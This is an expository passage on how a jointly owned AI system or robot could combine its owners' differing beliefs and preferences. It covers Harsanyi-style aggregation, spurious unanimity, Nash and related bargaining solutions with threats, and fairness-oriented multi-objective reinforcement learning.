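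When the members have different beliefs, the robot has to judge how well dinner serves Mira by Mira's beliefs and how well the fence serves Jon by Jon's, after updating both sets of beliefs on what it has seen. Whoever predicted the weather better will have more influence over what the robot does next, though it never has to decide which of them is right about the storm. Critch finds this a little counterintuitive, since being good at forecasting doesn't make someone's wishes more important. The hidden coin links a fact about the world to the question of what the robot ought to pursue, although neither Alice nor Bob believes in this link. Critch speculates that a person roughly following such a policy for several outlooks might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

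### When would a disagreement last?

The rule relies on the model's assumption that the members know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own. This excludes many ordinary disagreements. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she may revise her own belief because he might have been in the kitchen. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) recounts Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that if two agents start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) So if two rational members' current probabilities are common knowledge and still differ, the members must have started from different probabilities.

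If Bob has seen the cake, Alice would do better to find out what he saw than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in exchange for Bob's information, but doesn't offer a procedure for such trades. Each member could say how their beliefs would depend on the other's, and they could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, in which case somebody has to choose one. Members may also have reasons to misreport what they believe.

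### Agreement for opposite reasons

The results so far assume that a coalition should respect any preference that its members share ex ante. Philippe Mongin questioned this in a paper written in 1997 and published in 2015. He imagined a poor country, L, beside a rich and rapidly modernising one, T. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of L agree. Some people in L want their traditional way of life to disappear and believe that the bridge will bring in enough people and goods from T to end it. The others love it and believe that the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin argued that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it. He called such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

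The argument is that an outside observer needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and that people's preferences alone don't provide one. The observer has to look at the beliefs and utilities behind those preferences. In L these conflict, and the Pareto principle gives the observer no basis for choosing whose to adopt. The bridge may still be a good idea, but unanimity isn't enough to show that it is. Such cases aren't rare. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree spuriously. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) point out in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* that this casts doubt on a common way of evaluating institutions such as financial markets, where much of the trade may depend on such disagreements.

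*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Two men are due to fight, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If they agreed about the chances, they couldn't both want to fight, because each would need a chance of winning above 5/6. Whoever wins, the total utility is 1 − 5 = −4, compared with 0 for no duel. Yet a machine that followed Critch and Russell's rule and could only allow or forbid the duel would have to allow it. Similarly, the cake bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing produces 40.

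Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition. The coalition has to follow its members' shared preference between two options only if they all agree on the probabilities of the outcomes under both. This restriction allows the coalition to pool utilities and probabilities separately. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a coalition that maximises expected utility meets the restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Without further conditions, some of the weights could be negative.

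The condition about agreed probabilities also determines how the coalition deals with disputed ones. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of 1/2. Then everyone is indifferent between a bet that pays one prize if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the same bet with the prizes swapped. The coalition has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The proof uses geometry to extend this to the other events. For Alice and Bob, averaging their probabilities equally gives red a probability of 1/2. A robot that also puts equal weights on their utilities then splits the cake, even though both would rather bet.

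Averaging can also go wrong when people's beliefs rest on different information. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which only a few of the balls, say 5%, are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Both are then asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Alice has drawn a white ball, so she thinks the number is even only if Bob drew one too, and says 5%. Bob has also drawn a white ball and says 5% for the same reason. The average is 5%, but anyone who hears both answers, including Alice and Bob, can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Critch and Russell's assumption that members know one another's beliefs rules out such cases.

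### Other limits on unanimity

Later authors tried to exclude bets without giving up so much of the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) argue that people generally accept trade based on different tastes, since tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* therefore counts one option as an improvement on another only if every member prefers it and there is some shared belief under which every member would prefer it. The duel fails this test, and so does the cake bet, because Alice would prefer the bet to sharing only if the probability of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

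Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* that everyone must prefer the new option under each member's beliefs. This test can reject ordinary insurance that the no-betting test allows. Suppose Mira offers to pay Jon $100 if a storm breaks his fence, in return for $25 now. Mira thinks the risk is 10% and Jon thinks it is 30%. The deal passes the no-betting test because, if the risk were 20%, Mira would still gain $5 on average and Jon, if he is cautious enough, would still buy the cover. But by Jon's estimate of 30%, Mira loses $5 on average, so the deal fails the test that Gayer and colleagues propose. Their test seems too strict for a deal that spreads a real risk. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may also exclude too much in some cases where people don't have a single probability for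 each event.

Another group of economists, the ex post school, lets the members determine only the coalition's utility function, while whoever decides for the coalition supplies the probabilities. A robot with better weather data than its owners could work this way, using Harsanyi's fixed weights to combine their utilities and relying on its own forecast. Mongin objects that the school doesn't explain where the probabilities should come from. The school also relies on a sharp line between uncertain prospects and final outcomes, though few outcomes are final. Even winning a duel leads to further events that the two men could disagree about.

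Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds two faults in the restricted condition of 2004. First, people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Some may believe that Brexit harms the British economy because they think government advisers said so and they trust the advisers. Others may believe it because they think the advisers denied it and they don't trust them. The restricted condition counts this as genuine agreement.

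Second, averaging beliefs conflicts with updating them on new information. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the first man may be stronger, the second man may be stronger, or the second man may have a better weapon. The average of the two men's beliefs gives these possibilities probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. Then everyone learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. If the group updates its average by Bayes' rule, the probability that the first man is stronger is 83%. If the two men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, it is 72%. With the group utilities in the example, fighting is better than not fighting at 83% and worse at 72%, so the decision depends on whether the group averages before or after updating.

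*Logarithmic pooling* avoids this by multiplying weighted powers of the members' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the duel it gives 80% in either order. Dietrich proved that, except when there are exactly two possible states, this is the only way to pool beliefs for a coalition that updates by Bayes' rule, depends continuously on its members' preferences, and respects unanimity whenever they share all their beliefs. Their utilities still combine by a weighted sum. However, if the members' beliefs differ at all, the coalition can reject a choice they all prefer. For example, before the news about the weapon, both men want to fight but the group doesn't.

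Whether a shared robot should accept its owners' bets depends partly on whether the question is being asked by an outside observer or by the owners themselves. Mongin criticises the Pareto principle, which tells an outside observer to adopt a preference that everyone shares. His criticism leaves largely intact the principle of democratic sovereignty, by which people may carry out what they have unanimously decided. Alice and Bob are deciding what to do with their own cake, and a robot that refuses their bet makes both of them worse off by their own estimates. Critch argues that such refusals also make people less willing to share a machine. The case for accepting the bet is weaker when two governments share a powerful AI system, because their citizens would bear the loss without having agreed to the bet. Even for Alice and Bob, as Critch and Russell acknowledge, the case holds only if the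 loser is still willing to honour the contract after seeing the cake.

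## How can bargaining set the terms of the compromise?

A coalition that avoids waste still has to choose among its Pareto optimal policies, which means choosing its weights. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine these weights, but the members can settle them by bargaining. Bargaining theory selects one agreement based on the available options and the disagreement point (what each member gets if the talks fail), without comparing Alice's units of utility with Bob's.

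### Nash's solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, approached the question by listing conditions that an agreement between two members should meet.

- *Pareto optimality*: the agreement is Pareto optimal, so it wastes nothing.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of a member's utility function doesn't change the agreement.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same after the members swap places, they get equal utilities.
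- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the members would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the options that leave neither member below the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), it picks the one with the largest product

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Each factor is what one member gains by agreeing.

Alice and Bob can give the whole cake to Alice, with utilities (30, 0), split it equally for (20, 20), or give it all to Bob for (0, 30). They can also draw lots between these options. We assume that they have the same beliefs. If they disagreed about the colour, the cake bet would also be an option. The Pareto optimal results lie on two straight lines that meet at the equal split. Moving along either line away from the equal split, one agent loses two units of utility for each unit the other gains. If neither gets any cake without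 an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the product of their utilities is largest at the equal split, where it is 400.

Now suppose that if the talks fail, Alice can go to a café, which is worth 15 to her. The disagreement point becomes (15, 0), and the equal split has a product of 5 × 20 = 100. If Alice gets *u*, which is at least 20, Bob gets 60 − 2*u*, so the product is (*u* − 15)(60 − 2*u*). This is largest at *u* = 22.5, where Bob gets 15 and the product is 112.5. They can reach this by splitting the cake with probability 3/4 and giving it all to Alice with probability 1/4. Alice's option of going to the café lowers Bob's utility from 20 to 15, even though she never uses it.

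The same numbers show why the conditions lead to the product. Scale invariance lets us measure Alice's gains in units of 7.5 and Bob's in units of 15. The point (22.5, 15) then gives each of them a gain of 1, and no agreement that both would accept has gains adding up to more than 2. If we add imaginary options until every pair of gains with a sum of 2 or less is available, the problem becomes symmetric, so Alice and Bob must choose a gain of 1 each. Independence means that the choice stays the same when we remove the imaginary options. This argument works for any convex set of options, because if an option had gains adding up to more than 2, mixing a little of it into the chosen point would increase the product.

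### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The imaginary options in this argument all favoured Bob. With them, he could have got as much as 30 while Alice kept her 15, but in the real problem he can get at most 22.5. Nash's rule gives him 15 either way. This seems odd if we think of extreme demands as bargaining chips, since Bob could offer to drop his in return for Alice dropping hers. But the independence condition has the advantage that nobody can change the agreement by adding an option that no one would choose, as the unwanted fourth project did when we put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

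In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derive a different rule by replacing independence with *monotonicity*. Suppose that new options let Jon get at least as much as before at every level of utility for Mira, and Mira's maximum stays the same. Under monotonicity, Jon must not end up with less. Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose Mira and Jon can mix (20, 0), (15, 15) and (0, 20), with Mira's utility listed first, and disagreement gives them nothing. Nash's rule picks (15, 15). If (20, 14) becomes available, the rule picks (20, 14), and Jon loses 1 although his opportunities have improved.

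Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule first finds the most that each member could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then picks the Pareto optimal result that gives both members the same fraction of their maximum gains. With the new option, Mira and Jon each get about 15.4. For the cake with disagreement point (0, 0), each could gain at most 30, and both can get two thirds of that, so the rule gives (20, 20), as Nash's does. With the café, Alice can gain at most 15 and Bob 22.5. Both can get 4/7 of their maximum gains, which brings Alice to about 23.6 and Bob to about 12.9.

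### Turning a bargain into weights

With the café, the Nash point also maximises a weighted sum. If Alice's weight is 2 and Bob's is 1, the sum is 2 × 22.5 + 15 = 60, and no available option has a higher sum. In general, a member's weight at the Nash point is inversely proportional to their gain. Alice gains 7.5 and Bob gains 15, so a small change that gives Alice δ₁ more and Bob δ₂ more raises the product of their gains by about 15δ₁ + 7.5δ₂. No available change from the Nash point can make this expression positive, because the product is already at its largest. The point therefore also maximises a sum with weights of 15 and 7.5, or 2 to 1.

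We can therefore see bargaining as a way of choosing weights. If the members have different beliefs, these weights are the starting weights in Critch and Russell's rule. However, the weights alone may not be enough. The equal split and (30, 0) also have a weighted sum of 60, so a robot given only the weights could choose either of them instead of the lottery that Alice and Bob agreed on.

The weights also depend on how many decisions the members settle at once. Suppose Mira and Jon have two decisions to make, and get nothing from either without an agreement. The kitchen decision gives either 9 to Mira or 3 to Jon, and the garden decision gives either 3 to Mira or 9 to Jon. If they bargain over each decision separately, Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss for each, and each person expects a total of 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. If they bargain over one policy for both decisions, they choose Mira's option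 for the kitchen and Jon's for the garden, and each gets 9. In the separate bargains, the ratio of Mira's weight to Jon's is 1 to 3 for the kitchen and 3 to 1 for the garden, whereas the single policy weights them equally in both. Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights for every decision, and here that makes both of them better off.

### Why the disagreement point invites threats

Bob may be able to raise his share by changing the disagreement point. If he can make sure, without making himself worse off, that the café turns Alice away, the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and his share under Nash's rule rises from 15 to 20. If he can lower her disagreement utility to −30, the rule gives Alice 15 and him 22.5. He doesn't have to carry out the threat, since they reach an agreement, but Alice has to believe he would.

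Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to such cases. Each member first commits to what they will do if the talks fail. Both know that the product rule will then be applied to the resulting disagreement point, so they choose these threats for their effect on the final agreement. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, recounts that Thomas Schelling described bargaining in general as a struggle to establish such commitments. Wolitzky adds that real talks often end in delay or failure, as in strikes, lawsuits and wars, and that a leading explanation is that the parties don't know what the others would accept. Nash's rule assumes that they do know, so it can recommend terms but is less reliable for predicting them.

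### Cooperation plus a contest

The theory is simpler if the members can pay each other and each values every extra dollar equally. Any agreement then divides a fixed total, and the rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky both split the gain over the disagreement point equally, so only the disagreement point remains to be chosen.

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) use an example of two hot-dog sellers, whom we will call Alice and Bob, to show how bargaining can set the terms of the compromise. Alice makes $3 per customer and Bob makes $1. There are 80 customers at the airport and 200 at the beach. If both sellers go to the same place, they split the customers there equally.

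| Where they sell | Alice earns | Bob earns | Half the total | Half of Alice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the airport | $120 | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| Alice at the airport, Bob at the beach | $240 | $200 | $220 | $20 |
| Alice at the beach, Bob at the airport | $600 | $80 | $340 | $260 |
| Both at the beach | $300 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

If Alice earns *a* and Bob earns *b*, we can write the pair as

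(*a*, *b*) = ((*a* + *b*)/2, (*a* + *b*)/2) + ((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2).

The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, splits the situation into a team game, in which both receive half the total, and a zero-sum contest, in which Alice gains half of her lead over Bob and Bob loses the same amount. In the team game, they do best with Alice at the beach and Bob at the airport, which gives them $340 each. In the contest, Alice does better at the beach wherever Bob goes, and Bob limits his loss to $100 by going there too. Adding the two results gives Alice 340 + 100 = $440 and Bob 340 − 100 = $240. The contest is hypothetical and is used only to calculate a payment. Alice actually sells at the beach, Bob sells at the airport, and she pays him $160.

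The contest accounts for how much a threat would hurt the person making it. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which one player can choose between $2 for each player and an alternative that leaves the other player with nothing. If she would still get $2 under the alternative, the CoCo value gives her $3 and the other player $1. If the alternative would leave her with a loss, they get $2 each, because she gains nothing from a threat that would cost her more than it would cost the other player.

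However, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value still rewards people for inventing low-cost ways to hurt one another. If you gain a way to do $1,000 of harm to someone at no cost to yourself, your position in the contest improves by half that amount, so you can demand $500 for not using it. Two companies or countries that expected to divide their gains this way would have a reason to spend money on weapons before they bargained.

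Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from a short list of axioms, one of which is that gaining an extra action never makes a player worse off. Diffractor would give up this axiom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel gives this driver an extra action, but the opponent can then demand that the driver swerve some of the time.

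But Kalai and Kalai give an example that supports the axiom. Two neighbours share a lawn, and one of them has to water it. The one who does gets 1 and the other gets 5, so it seems fair for the idle neighbour to pay 2, which leaves each with 3. If a neighbour whose sprinkler broke could keep the full 5, both would want to break their own sprinkler first. The axiom removes this incentive by ensuring that nobody can profit from losing an option. Kalai and Kalai grant that the payment looks less fair if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it. Giving up the axiom may therefore stop people from building weapons but encourage them to disable themselves.

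A less drastic change is to base the disagreement point on what the members would really do if the talks failed. Diffractor suggests using a *correlated equilibrium*, a plan in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, tells each member what to do, and nobody can gain by disobeying it alone. The members would then divide the gain over this plan equally. Bob could no longer threaten to do something he wouldn't want to do if the talks failed. But most situations have many such equilibria, some better for Alice and some for Bob, so they would have to bargain over which one to use.

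### Harsanyi's generalisation to larger groups

With three or more members, some of them can also join forces against the rest. The usual way to divide money in a larger group is the *Shapley value*. We imagine the members joining one at a time, pay each one what their arrival adds, and average over all the possible orders. Suppose that a cake worth $12 needs Alice's oven and one baker, and that Bob and Carol can both bake. Alice adds $12 in the two-thirds of orders where she doesn't arrive first, so she gets $8. Bob adds $12 only in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, which is one of six, so he gets $2. Carol gets $2 for the same reason.

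In 1963 Harsanyi combined this idea with Nash's threats in a solution that has to meet several conditions at once. The solution works for any number of members and doesn't require money.

1. Each member has a weight, which serves as an exchange rate between utilities.
2. For every way of dividing the members into two camps, we imagine a contest in which each camp maximises its own weighted total minus the other's.
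3. The results of these contests determine what each camp is worth, and the members divide the gains by the Shapley value.
4. The division has to be achievable, and it has to maximise the weighted sum with the same weights that we started with.

With two members and a fixed disagreement point, this gives Nash's solution. In the café example the weights are 2 and 1, so Alice's 15 at the café counts as 30 and the largest weighted sum is 60. Dividing the gain of 30 equally gives Alice 45 and Bob 15. Alice's 45 converts back to a utility of 22.5, as we found before. With two members and money, Harsanyi's solution gives the CoCo value.

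This kind of value therefore also rewards the power to harm, now for every coalition that could form. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman extend it to large groups with private information. They present it as a measure of what each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to make threats. It is a reasonable way to measure how strong a player's position is, but it doesn't follow that stronger players deserve more, which depends on whose interests should count.

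Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, limit the effect of a group's power to walk away. They maximise the product of the members' gains, as Nash did, but require the agreement to give each smaller group at least what it could get alone. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol can share $12 and get nothing individually, but that Alice and Bob could make $10 without Carol. The product is largest at $4 each, which Alice and Bob would reject because they would get only $8 between them. If they must get at least $10, the product is largest at $5, $5 and $2. If we instead made $5, $5 and $0 the disagreement point and split the remaining $2 equally, Carol would get only about $0.67.

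### The ROSE value

Diffractor's article left the problem of threats open, but Diffractor later proposed replacing the CoCo value with the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"). It again assumes that members can pay each other. One member goes first and commits to an action. The second member would normally choose the reply that earns them the most, but the first pays them just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest of the gain. The second member can then propose a plan with an even higher total, as long as it guarantees the first member what they have already secured. We work this out with each member going first and average the results.

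If Alice has the initiative, she commits to the beach. Bob would otherwise join her there and earn $100, so she pays him $20 to sell at the airport, where he earns $80. She keeps $580. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to the beach. Alice would otherwise join him there and earn $300, so he pays her $60 to sell at the airport, where she earns $240. This leaves him with $140. Alice then proposes that they swap places, which raises their total from $440 to $680. She guarantees him his $140 and keeps $540. Averaged over the two cases, Alice gets $560 and Bob gets $120.

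In general, let M be the highest possible total, and let S₁ and S₂ be what the two members can secure when they have the initiative. The first member's ROSE value is then

½S₁ + ½(M − S₂).

Suppose Bob gets a button that destroys $200 of Alice's income wherever she sells. If he commits to the beach and presses it, she makes $100 there and $40 at the airport. She still makes $60 less at the airport, so he has to pay her as much as before to move there. The button therefore gains him nothing, whereas under the CoCo value it gains him $100.

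A threat that depends on the other member's reply has a different effect. Suppose Alice can sabotage Bob's cart, costing him $200, but only if he comes to the beach. His best reply is then to sell at the airport for $80, so she no longer has to pay him the $20.

| Situation | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| No threats | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Bob can destroy $200 of Alice's income wherever she sells | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
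| Alice can do $200 of damage to Bob, but only at the beach | $540, $140 | $570, $110 |

Alice's sabotage earns her $10 under the ROSE value, and more destructive sabotage would not earn her more. The value's author considers it an improvement but not a solution. If both members became good enough at punishing every reply except surrender, the result would approach a coin toss over who gets their way completely. The author later reported another rule that provably avoids conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

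Larger groups cause further difficulties. The author first tried to combine values for pairs of camps by Shapley's method, but this can give a member less than they could guarantee alone. Suppose one housemate has to spend $1 to stop a fire and doesn't care about the house, while the others care a great deal. The method gives this housemate a value close to −$1, so they would do better to let the house burn. The present definition avoids this by averaging directly over every order in which the members could have the initiative. With ten members there are more than 3.6 million orders, and the author hasn't found an efficient way to calculate the value. There is also no proof that a solution always exists when the members can't pay each other.

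Without money there can also be several solutions. As in Harsanyi's method, we need exchange rates that lead back to the point they came from. For Alice and Bob's cake with disagreement point (0, 0), equal weights lead to (20, 20), weights of 2 to 1 lead to (22.5, 15), and weights of 1 to 2 lead to (15, 22.5). These three solutions stay the same even if Bob can make disagreement as bad as −30 for Alice, a threat that raised his share to 22.5 under Nash's rule. Alice prefers (22.5, 15) and Bob prefers (15, 22.5). One proposal is that they treat this choice as a new bargaining problem with a better disagreement point, and repeat the process until little is left to argue about. A stubborn member could still hold out in every round.

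## How does a reinforcement learning agent pursue a joint objective?

Once the members have agreed on weights, their machine must still choose its actions. If it has a model of how each member thinks the world works, it can plan backwards from the last step, as Critch and Russell's rule requires. Otherwise it can use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward over time. Each member has a separate reward, and the agent has to combine them. A weighted sum is the easiest combination to learn, but it can lead the agent to neglect a member completely.

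### Two principals on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule for shifting weights in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. They added a second goal and gave the agent two principals. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring square instead.

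The agent's best move depends on its position and on the current weights, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Desai and colleagues therefore used point-based value iteration, a planning method that computes values for a sample of beliefs (331 in this case) and extends the results to the rest.

In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent set off for goal 2 in the top right corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so every success multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had grown about sixfold, which would take principal 1 from half of the total weight to 86%. At frame 9 the agent turned down towards goal 1. In the second test the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so it lost all influence at once and the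 agent went to goal 2.

A principal who sees the agent turn away from their goal may want to end the arrangement. To find out when, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each situation the agent passed through, using the losing principal's beliefs about the ice. In the first test, principal 2's estimated chance of reaching goal 2 stayed good until frame 9, then fell sharply. In the second, principal 1 lost hope after the first failed move. The principals could not quit, so the experiment shows when they would be tempted to, but not what would happen if they did.

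One of the paper's three reviewers at NIPS (2018) called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto optimal policy, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a less wasteful one that favours somebody else. One possible reply is that a taste for fairness belongs in the members' utility functions, so that an unfair policy isn't better for someone who dislikes it. But this makes the utility functions harder to write down, and the same reviewer already thought that the method requires too much information from people, because it needs their exact beliefs, which they may be unwilling or unable to state.

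Another reviewer was more hopeful about honesty, because a principal who reports a false model of the world will lose weight in the joint objective when that model predicts badly. But this reviewer objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent has both models from the start and calculates its policy from them, which is planning rather than learning from rewards. Two reviewers also wanted harder tests than a small grid on which the agent always knows its location.

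### One reward for each member

In *multi-objective* reinforcement learning, each action earns a list of rewards, which can contain one number for each member. A member's *return* is the sum of their rewards over a whole run. If the weights are fixed, the agent can multiply each reward by its member's weight and add the results into a single number at every step. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, for the plain sum, this is the same problem as serving one imaginary person who receives the total. The agent can therefore use the *Bellman equation*, on which most ordinary methods rely. It sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the value of continuing as well as possible.

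But a total ignores how the rewards are distributed. With equal weights, returns of (10, 0) beat (4, 4). In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery company whose agent completes more deliveries than before but neglects some locations. When the engineers increase the weights on those locations, the agent starts to neglect others. In their simulation of a taxi that can carry one passenger at a time, no set of weights led the agent to serve every route.

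This is consistent with the earlier result that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. A policy that serves everybody may only tie for the maximum with policies that serve one member, as the lottery in the café example did, and an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to pick it over them.

Some researchers train agents to maximise *Nash welfare*, the geometric mean of the members' returns. With two members, this is the square root of the product, so returns of (4, 4) score 4 and returns of (10, 0) score 0. Nash welfare ranks results in the same order as Nash's bargaining solution if disagreement gives everyone zero. Mandal proposed four axioms for a fair objective in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proved that only Nash welfare satisfies them all. Mandal also proved that the reward an agent loses while learning to maximise Nash welfare can grow exponentially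 with the number of members.

Nash welfare doesn't depend on the units of the rewards. Fan and colleagues tested this in a task where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords and gets a separate reward for each. When all three were worth the same, an agent that maximised a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, this agent collected swords and ignored gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare kept roughly the same mix.

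### Does the agent average first or multiply first?

When the joint objective is a product of the members' returns, it matters whether we combine the returns in each run before averaging over runs or average first, whereas for a sum the order makes no difference. Suppose a robot serving two members can toss a fair coin between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), or provide (4, 4) for certain. If we multiply first and then average, the coin toss scores 0 and the certain option scores 16. If we average first, the coin toss scores 25 and the certain option still scores 16.

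| Policy | Expected returns | Product of the expected returns | Expected value of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Certain result | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

The coin toss wins by 25 to 16 if we average first, but scores 0 if we multiply first, because one member gets nothing however the coin lands. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the first method the scalarisation of the expected return and describes it as standard but not the only option. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), this method is still the more common choice in multi-objective learning, while game theorists usually apply the formula to each outcome before averaging.

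*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice should depend on how people experience the results. A company that processes many videos every day cares about its average costs and delays, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how that treatment turns out.

As with the egalitarian rule, each method breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions if we treat returns as utilities. If we multiply first, we reject the coin toss even though both members prefer it ex ante. If we average first, we violate independence. Only a weighted sum avoids both problems, but with equal weights it led to (10, 0).

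*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) averages each person's utility over the possible statements before combining utilities across people. Its method writes a statement on behalf of several people one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It builds a tree of possible statements, finds the lottery over complete statements with the highest product of people's expected utilities, and works backwards from that lottery to get a probability for each next token. The lottery can be fair before a statement is drawn, but if the group publishes only one statement, it may suit some members much better than others.

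Mertens and colleagues add a third possibility, applying the formula at every step. They simulated a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. The worst task exposes the most experienced worker to an average of 17.5 units of poison a day and the least experienced to 56. The harm rises steeply around 25 units in a day or 400 in a month, then levels off.

An agent that scored each month separately rotated the workers and kept everyone near the monthly threshold. An agent that first averaged over months protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third, because harm levels off as exposure rises, so poisoning one person badly can do less total harm than pushing three people slightly over the limit. An agent that scored each day separately mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skills.

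Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores together, hoping to protect the workers on every timescale. The resulting policy gave the least experienced worker the worst task even more often. Each method used a different learning algorithm, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms, and each was run with only three random seeds. Still, the result suggests that a non-linear formula is not necessarily fair.

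### Remembering who has already benefited

A robot maximizing a weighted sum can ignore what its owners have already received, because that adds the same amount to the score of every option. If the formula is a product or otherwise non-linear, the best option can depend on what they have already received, so the Bellman equation no longer applies in its usual form.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) illustrates this with a formula that gives a weight of 0.8 to whichever member has the lower return and 0.2 to the other. Suppose Mira has already received 10 and Jon nothing. The robot can now give Jon 10 or give each of them 5.

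| Final choice | Score of the future rewards alone | Total returns | Score of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for Jon | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| 5 for each | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

A robot that remembers the past gives Jon his turn, whereas one that forgets it chooses the even split, which leaves him far behind. Under Critch and Russell's rule, history also changes how much influence each owner has, but the owner who predicted better gains influence, while here it is whoever has received less.

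Forgetting past rewards does more harm as the number of members grows. Fan and colleagues describe a case in which chance gives one of *n* people a reward of 1, and the agent can then give 1 to everybody except one person it chooses. If it remembers who was lucky, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. If its choice can't depend on the past, it leaves out the right person only one time in *n*. The rest of the time somebody ends up with nothing and the Nash welfare is 0, so the expected Nash welfare is 1/*n*.

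Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, tracks how much each member has received so far and estimates how much each will receive after each possible action. It adds the two amounts for each member and picks the action whose resulting totals give the highest welfare. In the taxi simulation, it had the highest Nash welfare of the four methods tested and the second-highest combined total. The weighted sum had the highest combined total and the lowest Nash welfare. A simpler method, which switched routes at fixed intervals, came close, but only after a search found the best interval, 227 steps. This method did worse at gathering resources, where taking turns isn't the best strategy.

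Welfare Q-Learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. Fan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their proof turns the division of a set of objects into a task for a robot, which reaches one object at each step and chooses who gets it. Dividing objects to maximise Nash welfare is known to be hard, so finding the robot's best policy must be hard too. The problem is much easier if we average each person's utility over the possible outcomes before calculating Nash welfare, because the robot can then give two people an equal chance of getting an object that it can't cut in half.

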